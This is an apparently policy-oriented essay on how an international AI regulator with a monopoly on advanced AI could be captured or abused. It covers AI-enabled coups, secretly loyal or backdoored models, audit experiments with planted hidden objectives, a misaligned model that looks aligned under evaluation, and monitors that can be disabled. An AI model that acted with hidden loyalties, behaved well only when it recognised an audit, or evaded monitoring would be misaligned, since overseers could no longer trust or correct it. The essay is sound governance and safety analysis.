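Senior staff still made the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. A corrupt leader in 2026 would therefore have needed some human accomplices, though perhaps not many engineers. Competition pushes companies to remove the remaining people because they slow the AI down. Anthropic reported that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions was spent waiting for human input. A regulator with no lawful competitors would face less of this pressure, so it could more easily keep people in jobs that AI did faster.

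### Three ways to take control

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes three routes to a takeover. It focuses mainly on heads of state, military officers and leaders of AI projects. The routes need some adjustment for an international agency, because a Director-General would start with no soldiers.

The simplest route is to replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. With capable AI, a Director-General could replace the agency's lawyers, who might resign in protest, with a system that wrote convenient legal opinions. Other systems could take over monitoring data centres and drafting pause orders. Member states might welcome these changes because each would save money. Without an army, the Director-General would probably still need a powerful ally, such as a member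 government that wanted to use the agency's models against its opponents at home.

Leaders could also build a secret loyalty into the AI. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026) identifies two groups as the greatest concern: senior people at AI companies, who can reach the training systems directly and get around security rules, and foreign states, which may have covert insiders. An international developer would have senior officials with the same access, and probably staff on loan from national governments. Because it would supply everyone, one altered model could end up in the ministries of a hundred countries. If that model helped to train the next one, it could pass the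 loyalty on.

A case from July 2025 suggests what a hidden preference might look like. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model knew who had made it. A deliberate loyalty that worked across many situations would be harder to build. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think attackers can already make models misbehave in response to a particular trigger, but that current models lack the awareness and skill to scheme persistently for someone. They expect this could change soon.

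The third route is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A leader who alone can use the best AI strategists and hackers may not need anyone's loyalty. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve one famous mathematics problem. A Director-General could use a similar team to try to win a vote in the Executive Council, while the Council's members relied on human advisers and weaker models. An agency that only inspected companies would rarely have this advantage, because the companies would have better AI, but an agency with a legal monopoly on advanced AI would have it permanently.

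### The argument that an AGI project could become a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world without anyone planning it. Their argument has roughly five steps.

1. Researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.
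2. The project has to choose a model specification, a document that sets out how the AI should behave. Its governing board would most naturally have the last word on unclear cases and amendments, and so would control the AGI and the systems it builds.
3. AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.
4. Unless others step in quickly, the project gains an overwhelming advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
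5. The project then decides what happens next. It could share its power, but nobody else could make it do so.

MacAskill and Hadshar think that a private company is the least likely to get this far, because its government can watch it and seize it. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding essential chip-making equipment. A group of governments would be harder to restrain, since it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps control of the whole chip supply chain. They still prefer a multilateral project, because its members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. In an international regulator, the same partnership that protects members from one another would therefore make the body harder for outsiders to stop.

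The argument assumes that the board can control its superintelligence, which nobody has yet achieved. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes alignment as unsolved, and leaders of the main AI companies agree. If researchers never solve it, the board might have no control over its system at all. That would be little comfort, because a misaligned AI could itself take over, which MacAskill and Hadshar treat as a separate possibility.

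They also say that the outcome depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the explosion is. A simple model shows how these interact. Suppose that one number could measure an AI's capability and that it doubled every *d* months. A project *L* months ahead of its nearest rival would be ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

Pistillo and colleagues put the current doubling time at about four months, at which rate a six-month lead amounts to a factor of 2.8. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would amount to a factor of 64, but only if progress continued at that pace for at least six months. If rivals could copy the new methods and halve the lead, the factor would fall to eight. No single number really measures capability, and a system 64 times as good at research wouldn't necessarily win a war.

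MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that progress could run into bottlenecks, competitors could soon catch up and real-world effects could be slow. Even if an AI can design a factory in an afternoon, people still have to build it. AI companies are less sceptical and expect that an early lead could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself", though they have an obvious interest in investors believing this.

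A treaty that barred everyone else from advanced development would weaken the usual objections to the idea that one developer could pull far ahead, because the law would hold its rivals back. If the regulator started level with everyone else and its systems doubled in capability once a year while outside systems stood still, its systems would be 1,024 times as capable after ten years, even without an intelligence explosion. At that pace, member states would at least have years to notice the problem and react.

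MacAskill and Hadshar describe the essay as closer to work in progress than their usual publications and don't currently plan to take it further. They call its recommendations "weakly held" and claim only that taking the scenario seriously makes certain arrangements more desirable, not that those arrangements are best overall.

### Why a mistake might be permanent

People outside an ordinary international organisation can often correct it. The Metals Company turned to American law when it was dissatisfied with the International Seabed Authority, and the United States could leave the World Health Organization and still run its own hospitals. A country that left a regulator with a monopoly on advanced AI might have no advanced models for its hospitals, tax office or armed forces. If it started training its own models, it could face the attacks that the MIRI draft permits.

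Without a rival developer, outsiders would also find it harder to show that the regulator was wrong. Suppose its officials announced that a new medical model was too dangerous to share, but secretly let one government use it. Independent scientists could ask for evidence but would have no comparable model on which to repeat the tests.

Automated enforcement would remove another chance to correct a bad decision. Today, an official who wants to cut off a country's computing power must persuade engineers to do it, and the engineers can ask why. The official would not need their cooperation if the chips shut down automatically when the regulator withdrew its authorisation.

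These problems would matter more because corruption often takes years to discover, as it did in athletics and at UNOPS. In that time the regulator could train several generations of AI, each helping to build the next.

An honest mistake could last just as long. Suppose the founders told the AI to preserve the treaty above almost everything else. Years later a government proposes relaxing the halt, and officials ask the AI for advice. It recommends against the change and gives persuasive reasons. The officials, who have come to rely on its analysis, have no good way to tell whether it gave that advice because the treaty is still wise or because the original instruction was faulty.

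A mistake might still be reversible. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and the country hosting them could cut the power. This would work only while people controlled the power supply and the AI ran nowhere else. Founders could also require several governments to cooperate before anyone could decrypt the model weights, or give several governments an off-switch.

### A public rule against loyalty to one person or country

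A published model specification would at least make the AI's intended loyalties public. It could state that the AI must not favour any person or country, including the Director-General and the largest contributors, and must refuse to help anyone hide information from the Council. Outsiders could then compare the AI's behaviour with the text. If the Director-General wanted the AI to be openly loyal to him or her, someone would have to change the document in public or visibly ignore it.

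An instruction to "obey the regulator" could in practice mean obeying whoever currently runs it, so the AI's instructions would need careful wording. It might be better to tell the AI to follow orders that officials issue through the proper procedure, and to treat an attempt to bypass that procedure as a reason to stop. The AI would then have to judge difficult cases. In an emergency, for example, a Director-General may have a good reason to issue an unusual order, and an AI that refused too readily could delay the shutdown of a dangerous model.

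Whoever can amend the specification also controls the AI, as in the second step of MacAskill and Hadshar's argument. The specification only describes what the developers say they want. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes loyalties that developers have written down, which public scrutiny may be able to deal with, from hidden ones, which take technical work to find.

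### Can audits find a hidden loyalty?

Researchers test auditing methods by training models to have a hidden objective and then seeing whether people or AI systems can find it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three small models to favour one politician in particular circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The models favoured that politician in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger the behaviour, and almost never favoured a different one. Auditors who could only talk to the models found nothing unless they knew in advance which politician to ask about.

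In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then had ten guesses, only one of which had to be right. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same agent a tool that trains a model to describe its own behaviour. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) developed a similar tool that also uses the model's training data.

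| What the auditors had | How often they succeeded | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0% | Lamerton and Roger |
| Conversation, and the name of the politician | At most 17% with any one technique | Lamerton and Roger |
| Conversation only | 35.5% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Conversation and the best of 12 extra tools | 58.0% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| The hardest group of models, averaged over all tools | 22.2% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
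| Conversation and a self-description tool | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| The model, its training data and a self-description tool | All seven behaviours | Kutsyk and Zieliński |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and counted success differently, but auditors seem to do much better when they can examine more than the model's answers. Lamerton and Roger found that another AI could pick out the planted examples in the training data even when they made up only about 3% of it, although its accuracy fell as the examples became rarer. An international regulator should therefore give auditors its training data and model weights as well as chat access. Auditors would also need proof that the records were complete, because someone planting a loyalty would try to hide the relevant data.

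Auditors can also find many odd behaviours and miss the reason for them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tried their tool on a model that secretly tried to exploit the system scoring its answers. The tool revealed 16 of the model's 52 known habits but never the goal behind them. Auditors of a regulator's model might notice a few slightly favourable answers about one country's data centres and never discover that the model was working for that country.

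Sheshadri and colleagues describe two games in which human teams audited models. In the first, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In the second, with only outside access, auditors could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

Future audits could go better or worse than these experiments suggest. The agent in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added through narrow extra training may be easier to find than those that develop across a model's whole training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly says it is unclear whether success with implanted behaviours carries over to natural ones. AuditBench also can't show how often auditors would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in it had one. A government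 that wanted to stop the regulator's work might use such a false report to do so.

Audits may also miss problems in large models. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a misaligned large model that attacked outside systems in simulations but looked aligned in ordinary evaluations. AISI has found that models can still reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use when asked, so a secretly loyal model might behave well whenever it recognised an audit.

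The regulator's leaders should not decide what the auditors may see or publish. In what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped from the plan halfway through. If auditors faced the same limits at the regulator, governments would have little reason to trust an audit that found no problems.

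### Giving overseers the same AI

The most direct way to address the danger of exclusive access is to give other institutions access too. If the Council, national auditors and a court could all use the regulator's strongest models, they could check its claims, look for flaws in its security and prepare their own arguments. Each would need its own computing power, and the Director-General must not be able to read their questions or switch off their access. Otherwise, an auditor who used the models to investigate the Director-General would reveal the investigation.

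Overseers would probably need AI even to inspect the regulator's research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 human auditors full research records, some with deliberate flaws. The auditors scored 0.59 at telling flawed research from honest research, where 0.5 is chance, and fully identified 17% of the flaws, even with AI help. The AI auditor that found the most flaws scored 0.73 and identified 32% of them.

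If the regulator had the only advanced models, overseers would be using the regulator's own AI to audit its models. A secretly loyal model might protect itself, and even a copy that audited honestly could share the original's blind spots. Where several companies build advanced models, auditors can at least use one company's model to check another's. A monopoly developer could have separate teams train models independently, but this would cost much more, and one Director-General might control all the teams.

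Sharing models with overseers also creates risks. An overseer with access to a powerful hacking model could misuse it, and each additional copy of the weights would be another target for thieves. Overseers could use the models on secure computers without taking copies of the weights, which would reduce the risk of theft but leave the overseers dependent on whoever ran those computers.

### Records that officials cannot alter

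Banerjee and Aarne recommend audits of training data, programmes to detect hostile insiders, and tamper-proof logs. A log could record who gave the AI each instruction and what the AI did. To make tampering visible, the logging software adds a fingerprint to each entry, which is a short number calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If an official changes entry 40, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. Several governments could hold copies of the fingerprints without seeing the secrets in the log, and any of them could detect the change.

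But a fingerprint protects only what the log contains. An official might give an order in person, use a copy of the model on another computer or switch off the recording. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has acknowledged simple ways to disable its monitoring. The regulator could make the chips run an advanced model only while the log was working, which would help if nobody had tampered with the chips.

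Someone also has to read the log. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review around 50. At that rate, they would take almost two years to review 5,000 flags from a serious incident, though they would presumably work faster in an emergency. Even a thorough search can miss incidents. When Anthropic searched its records for cybersecurity incidents, it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

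Reviewers can also be too slow to prevent harm. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A delay of hours hardly matters in a bribery case, but it might if an AI is copying itself or changing its successor.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in the AI's work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto security screens. Overseers of an international regulator could send its AI an improper order in the Director-General's name, then check whether it obeyed and whether anyone reading the log noticed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published a thorough test of its human reviewers by November 2026.

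## One strong body, several bodies, or fewer powers

Even with good logs and independent auditors, outsiders would struggle to check a regulator that had the only advanced AI. Founders should therefore ask whether they need one powerful body. They could divide the authority among several institutions, or create one body and give its officials less to decide.

### For and against a single body

A central body could stop a race that no participant can safely quit on its own. If the same limit applies everywhere and the same inspectors check it, a cautious government loses little by obeying, and a company can't escape the rules by moving its data centres abroad. In an emergency, one official could halt training worldwide without first persuading twenty national regulators.

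*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from the history of other international institutions. Trade is an example in favour of centralisation, since the World Trade Organization's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. Environmental policy, spread over hundreds of agreements, has been less coherent. From 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to resolve this conflict with climate policy.

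But central bodies are slow to set up. Nineteen countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months in 1947, but the trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. Strict rules can also keep important countries out. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the country later left anyway. An AI treaty would need the United States even more, so American negotiators would be in a strong position to demand exceptions.

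A central body is also the regulator most worth capturing. Lobbyists can concentrate on it, and if they succeed, no other regulator is left to resist them. However, Cihon and colleagues point out that having many institutions can also favour powerful interests, because those interests can afford to send people to every meeting. For example, a company with 200 lobbyists could cover ten regulators, which a charity with two staff could not do.

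"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" concludes that the results of centralisation depend on the central body's design, and that a bad one could be worse than fragmentation because it would block better attempts. The paper discussed centralisation in the abstract, five years before the MIRI draft. The powers in that draft make the warning more serious, because a mistake would affect every large training run in the world.

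In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) use the constitutional principles of federalism and the separation of powers to argue for spreading authority out. They acknowledge that their proposals assume liberal-democratic states. A treaty that included China could not make that assumption.

### MIRI's comparison with private development

Scher and colleagues answer the worry about tyranny by saying that, without their treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people to control it. The treaty would stop anyone from building it and give governments time to prepare. This is a good argument for a halt, because officials enforcing one could take bribes and bully small countries, but they would have no superintelligence to replace an army. The argument is much weaker for an international body that builds superintelligence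 itself, since its board might also have about ten members.

The comparison also assumes that somebody could control the superintelligence. Scher and colleagues most fear that nobody will, because they think developers are not on track to solve alignment. Suppose that, without a treaty, there is an 80% chance that a company builds superintelligence, and a 10% chance that it can control it if it does. The probability of rule by a handful of people is then 8%, and that of loss of control is 72%. On these invented numbers, the case for a treaty would be overwhelming, but mostly because of the danger of losing control. The treaty would reduce the risk of tyranny only if the risk under the treaty were below 8%, and with a poorly guarded regulator it might not be. Someone who thought the company had a 60% chance of controlling its system would get 48% for rule by a few people and 32% for loss of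 control. The comparison with one to ten people would then matter much more.

Besides leaving a company lightly supervised, governments could regulate several competing companies, take over the leading project, or certify one another's regulators. Scher and colleagues reject licensing and a joint global project because nobody, including a regulator, knows how to align superintelligence. That is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that those plans would concentrate power more than the halt they propose. Governments could also adopt the same halt but give the officials who run it much less discretion, and the objection doesn't apply to that option.

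### Forethought's comparison with three alternatives

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares more options. Its preferred project is a coalition of democracies that includes the United States and has a monopoly on developing AGI.

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages of an international project |
|---|---|---|
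| A US-only government project | More constraints on any one country; more legitimacy; more sharing of benefits; possibly a longer lead over rivals | More bureaucracy, which could mean falling behind or making dangerous mistakes; harder to keep secrets |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing and more time for safety; possibly better security | More concentration and abuse of power; less innovation |
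| A UN-led project | Easier to achieve; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy; less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

The risk of concentrated power is therefore a reason to prefer an international project to an American one, but also a reason to prefer well-regulated companies to an international project. Forethought tentatively prefers the international project, and its main reasons for doubt are concentration of power, poor decisions and the novelty of the arrangement. It gives no probabilities for these judgements and doesn't include a halt among the alternatives.

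The advantage over an American project also depends on the voting rules. In the proposed version, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone, but it would need other countries' agreement for major decisions, such as releasing model weights or changing the AI's basic goals. Those countries' influence would therefore depend heavily on who decided whether a question was major.

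### Common rules with national enforcement

Banking has common international standards without a global regulator. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards, such as how much capital banks should hold against losses, and national supervisors like the US Federal Reserve apply them. Mehta proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which national bodies would use a common reporting form and recognise one another's work. A corrupt official could then favour some companies in one country but couldn't sell a worldwide exemption.

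But a national supervisor may want its own companies to win. Suppose three countries require thorough safety tests and a fourth accepts a short questionnaire. Companies will be tempted to train their models in the fourth, and the other three will face pressure to relax their rules. A dangerous model trained in the fourth country could also harm all the others. Earlier Basel banking standards, which national supervisors enforced, did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

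*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests a way to put pressure on lenient countries. As in Belfield's plan, an international organisation would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. Members would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Similarly, in aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national safety oversight, and the United States can bar airlines from countries whose oversight is inadequate.

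Members might still hesitate to punish an important trading partner. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that a country should have to enforce the bans to keep its own certificate. This would reverse the usual coordination problem, because countries would have to act together to let a cheat off rather than to punish one.

The central officials would have much less to sell, because they would grant no licences to companies and see fewer trade secrets. But a whole country's access to foreign markets would depend on its certificate, so governments would still compete to influence the certifiers. A small country might lose its certificate over a minor fault, while few members would dare to cut off American or Chinese products. Trager and colleagues recognise that states might use the organisation for political ends, and want its board to include technical experts, civil society and countries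 without advanced AI. Their scheme excludes military and intelligence systems, so a government could move a forbidden project into a military laboratory.

### Several developers instead of one

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories, which would develop defences against AI that had escaped human control and share their discoveries with one another. If one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of its system, the others would have AI of similar strength.

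But sharing makes theft easier. If five laboratories hold the same secrets and each has a 5% chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 23%. Laboratories that shared less would be safer from theft, but one might then get far ahead of the rest. Bengio also wants much of the research to stay confidential, which would make it harder for outsiders to notice misconduct.

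The network would need an umbrella organisation to set safety standards and perhaps to pool computing power and part of the funding. Its head could reward cooperative laboratories and withhold resources from difficult ones, so control of the budget might centralise the network. Bengio did warn that licensing only a few laboratories could give the people in charge of them excessive power. Two years later, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) named concentration of power among strong actors as one of three new kinds of catastrophic risk from AI.

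*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead describes a model in which one or more AGI companies sell shares to people and governments around the world, while the host country regulates them. The companies and the host government would both have significant power, so neither could easily do whatever it liked. Foreign governments and wealthy investors would have a reason to protect the companies, and perhaps less reason to race against them.

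Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally. Both are extremely unequal, and owning shares isn't the same as controlling a company. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about 25% of the votes in the largest American companies. In Bostrom's example, some shares have one vote and others have 1,000. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. He calls the numbers illustrative and would prefer voting rights to be widely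 spread.

The host government is probably the greatest threat to this model, because it could seize the company once the company became valuable enough. Bostrom suggests protecting the company with treaties, data centres in several countries and remote off-switches under foreign control, which would make the model more like an international project. He also expects rivals such as China to continue their own work. His main defence is that every realistic option has serious flaws and that governments could start using this one immediately. His point about speed is persuasive, but wide share ownership wouldn't by itself stop a race or make anyone pause.

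### A central body that its members can switch off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy proposes a central body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, and relies on its members to restrain it. The body would gather most advanced chips at a few sites and supervise AI development there. The organization could use its most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as strengthening defences against cyberattacks. A large enough minority of members could switch the chips off remotely. As a last resort, individual countries could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities.

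A member of an ordinary international organisation can complain, withhold money or leave. An off-switch for the chips is a stronger check because it works even if the organisation's leaders ignore every vote. But governments have to notice an abuse before they can respond, and they might not notice a hidden loyalty or a single corrupt exemption. Switching off the chips also wouldn't recover model weights that someone had already copied.

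Countries could also abuse the checks. Once businesses and hospitals depended on the shared chips, a minority of members could threaten a shutdown to win trade concessions. Only countries with suitable weapons could bomb the sites, so this last resort would be available mainly to the great powers, and a government that misread the evidence could start a war.

### When separate regulators are harder to bribe

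In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) used a mathematical model and found that a government can reduce the harm from secret deals by dividing tasks and information among several regulators, even if none of them is honest. Each regulator knows less about the company, so it is less able to judge how large a bribe to ask for.

In a hypothetical example, a company needs clean reports on its model's hacking ability and its data centre's security, but the hacking report is bad. Hiding that report would be worth $100 million to the company if its security were sound, but only $40 million if the security report were also bad, because security repairs would delay the training run anyway.

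An official who carried out both inspections would know which situation the company was in, and could demand up to $100 million when its security was sound. An official who had seen only the hacking results would not know this, and would have to ask for $40 million or less to be sure that the company would agree. Member states could therefore outbid the company with a reward of slightly more than $40 million for an honest report, instead of more than $100 million.

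The result depends on the regulators making what Laffont and Martimort call "safe" offers, which the company accepts whatever its situation. Officials have good reason to be this cautious, because a company that refuses to pay a bribe knows who asked for it. But a bolder official who thought the security was 70% likely to be sound might demand $100 million. The demand would be worth $70 million on average, so the reward for honesty would have to be higher too.

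In the example, the benefit disappears if the two officials share their findings, or if one boss sees both reports and handles the negotiation. Putting the two inspections in separate divisions under the MIRI draft's Director-General would therefore provide little protection.

Separation also has a drawback. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) analysed a model in which one regulator moves before another. The company gained less from its private information than it would have under a single regulator, but the outcome was less efficient. In AI, this inefficiency might mean that some safe and useful models are never trained. These economic models show how separation could help or hurt, but they can't be used to estimate how large either effect would be at a real regulator.

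### One approval or every approval

Dividing authority can make a dangerous approval easier or harder to get. If several bodies can each approve a training run alone, applicants will look for the weakest, and adding another body gives them one more chance. If all the bodies must approve, an applicant has to persuade or bribe each of them, but any one of them can block the run.

Suppose five bodies each have a 10% chance of approving a dangerous run and a 10% chance of refusing a safe one, and they make their mistakes independently. If one approval is enough, an applicant that tries all five has a 41% chance of getting a dangerous run approved. If all five must approve, that chance falls to one in 100,000, but the system will also block 41% of safe runs.

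Officials who can block a training run can also demand bribes to allow it. If permission is worth $100 million to a company and each of the five officials who must approve secretly demands $25 million, the company will give up, although it could have afforded any one of the bribes. A competitor that wants to stop the run needs to influence only one official. The double approval in the MIRI draft would let the United States and China each hold back the other's companies while claiming to be careful.

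Trager and colleagues describe systems that combine the two approaches. More than forty organisations can certify wood under the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, so a timber company could look for a lenient one, but a single accreditor supervises them all. This supervision discourages lax certification, though it also makes the accreditor the obvious target for capture. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which oversees testing of electrical products, tries to prevent obstruction by barring countries from repeating one another's tests.

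An AI regulator could require more bodies to agree when a mistake would do more harm. One office could approve a routine training run, while an exemption to train above the legal limit might need the consent of every body, because nobody can undo the training of a dangerous model. Requiring some but not all of the bodies to agree is a middle option.

### Reducing what one body can sell

Founders who decided on a single body could still make it less valuable to capture. In Tullock's lottery, four rivals together spend three quarters of what a post is worth to them. Reducing its value from $10 billion to $1 billion would cut their spending from $7.5 billion to $750 million. Dividing it into four posts worth $2.5 billion each would not reduce spending, because rivals would still spend $7.5 billion across the four contests. Dividing the post would reduce spending if each part were worth much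 less without the others.

**Fixed rules.** The treaty itself could set the compute thresholds, list the permitted exemptions and cap the size of each. Officials couldn't then sell changes to these limits, because they would have no power to make them. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years, and a fixed limit would gradually allow more dangerous models.

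The treaty could lower the limit automatically each year, but algorithms don't improve at a steady rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Someone would need the authority to respond quickly to another discovery like that. The treaty could let officials tighten the limit in an emergency but not loosen it. A competitor might still bribe them to tighten it, but nobody could use this emergency power to get permission for a larger run.

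Formulas can also replace some decisions. Mehta would estimate how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying its training computation by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and its reach. Higher results would trigger stronger safeguards. Officials would still have discretion over the scores. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, would get 4 × 10²⁵. If an official accepted the company's argument that its autonomy was only 0.4, the result would fall to 2 × 10²⁵.

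Mehta suggests a compromise called guided discretion for another part of the system. Officials would make the final decision but would have to respond publicly to a standard measure. A corrupt official could still depart from the measure, but would have to give an explanation that experts could challenge.

A body that may regulate only very large training runs is a much less attractive target for corruption or capture than one that may regulate "AI". Scher and colleagues also favour narrow authority, but say that research restrictions may eventually extend to other ways of building AI if those seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Each extension could be sensible and still give officials control over another group of scientists and companies. Founders could require member states to approve every extension. This would slow the response to a new danger, but it would prevent officials from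 extending their own power.

**Limits on data.** The MIRI draft would require monitoring people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. A database of what these people worked on and whom they met would be valuable to any government that wanted to recruit or threaten them.

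The regulator could often ask for less information. To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors may need measurements from the chips but not the company's code. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips will eventually reduce the number of inspections. The law could also forbid member states from using safety reports for espionage or trade policy, and require the regulator to delete trade secrets after a fixed time. The regulator should keep records of its officials' decisions much longer, because corruption often takes years to discover.

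Licensing, inspection and adjudication could go to separate offices, so that one decides on applications, another collects the evidence and a third settles disputes. In the invented medical exemption, the division head was able to weaken the test results because the testers took her instructions. She couldn't have done so if the testers had worked for an independent inspectorate that sent its full results to both the licensing office and the Council.

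Each office would need its own budget and a head whom the Director-General could not dismiss. Separating the offices would cause delays, which could be dangerous if inspectors found a model trying to escape. The inspectors might therefore need the power to stop a run for a few days on their own authority. The run could then resume unless the licensing office confirmed the order.

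## Voting rules, vetoes and locks that need several parties

Separate offices can check one another only if no single government controls them all. Much therefore depends on how many member states must agree before the regulator can act, and whether one state can block it. Governments argued over the same questions about nuclear energy in 1946 and never settled them.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a UN commission with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because inspectors couldn't detect misuse of a technology they didn't understand.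 The proposed Authority is probably the closest precedent for an international body with a monopoly on advanced AI.

The UN Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto sanctions. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might be able to build a bomb within 12 months, so there would be little time for debate.

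The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that the veto should stay "in any circumstances", as the newspaper Press reported in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946). His position had softened by the following February, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He agreed that violators must be punished and that the control body could take some decisions by majority, even about inspections. But he wanted the Security Council to decide on sanctions under its usual rules, which gave the Soviet Union a veto. He complained that removing the veto meant assuming from the start that the great powers would break the agreement.

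The Soviet Union had good reason to expect to lose votes. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Australian delegation to the United Nations' *Cablegram UN1072* (1946). Gromyko later objected that an unfriendly majority in the control body could make one-sided decisions, according to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a press report in Papers Past. An authority without a veto looked to the Soviet government as if the United States had already captured it, while the American government believed that a veto would make it impossible to punish the Soviet Union.

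The Baruch Plan still needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could veto, and it never took effect. The dispute over the veto may not have been the main reason. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, while the United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned it. A better voting rule would hardly have helped if neither government was willing to go without the weapon.

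### How the MIRI draft handles disagreement

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China a veto each. Both must agree to every proactive decision of the Executive Council, and either can overrule the Technical Body.

| Decision | Result if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Starting a monitored training run | No run |
| Granting an exemption | No exemption |
| Pausing a run that shows worrisome behaviour | The run continues |
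| Inspecting a suspected secret site | No inspection |
| Finding that a country broke the treaty | No finding |
| Amending the treaty | No change |

Disagreement is fairly safe in the first two cases, because nobody trains anything new, but more dangerous in the next three. If the Technical Body paused a Chinese company's run, China could apparently veto the order, and the United States could do the same for an American company. The founders could avoid this by exempting pause orders from the veto for, say, two weeks, and letting a pause end early only if both governments agree.

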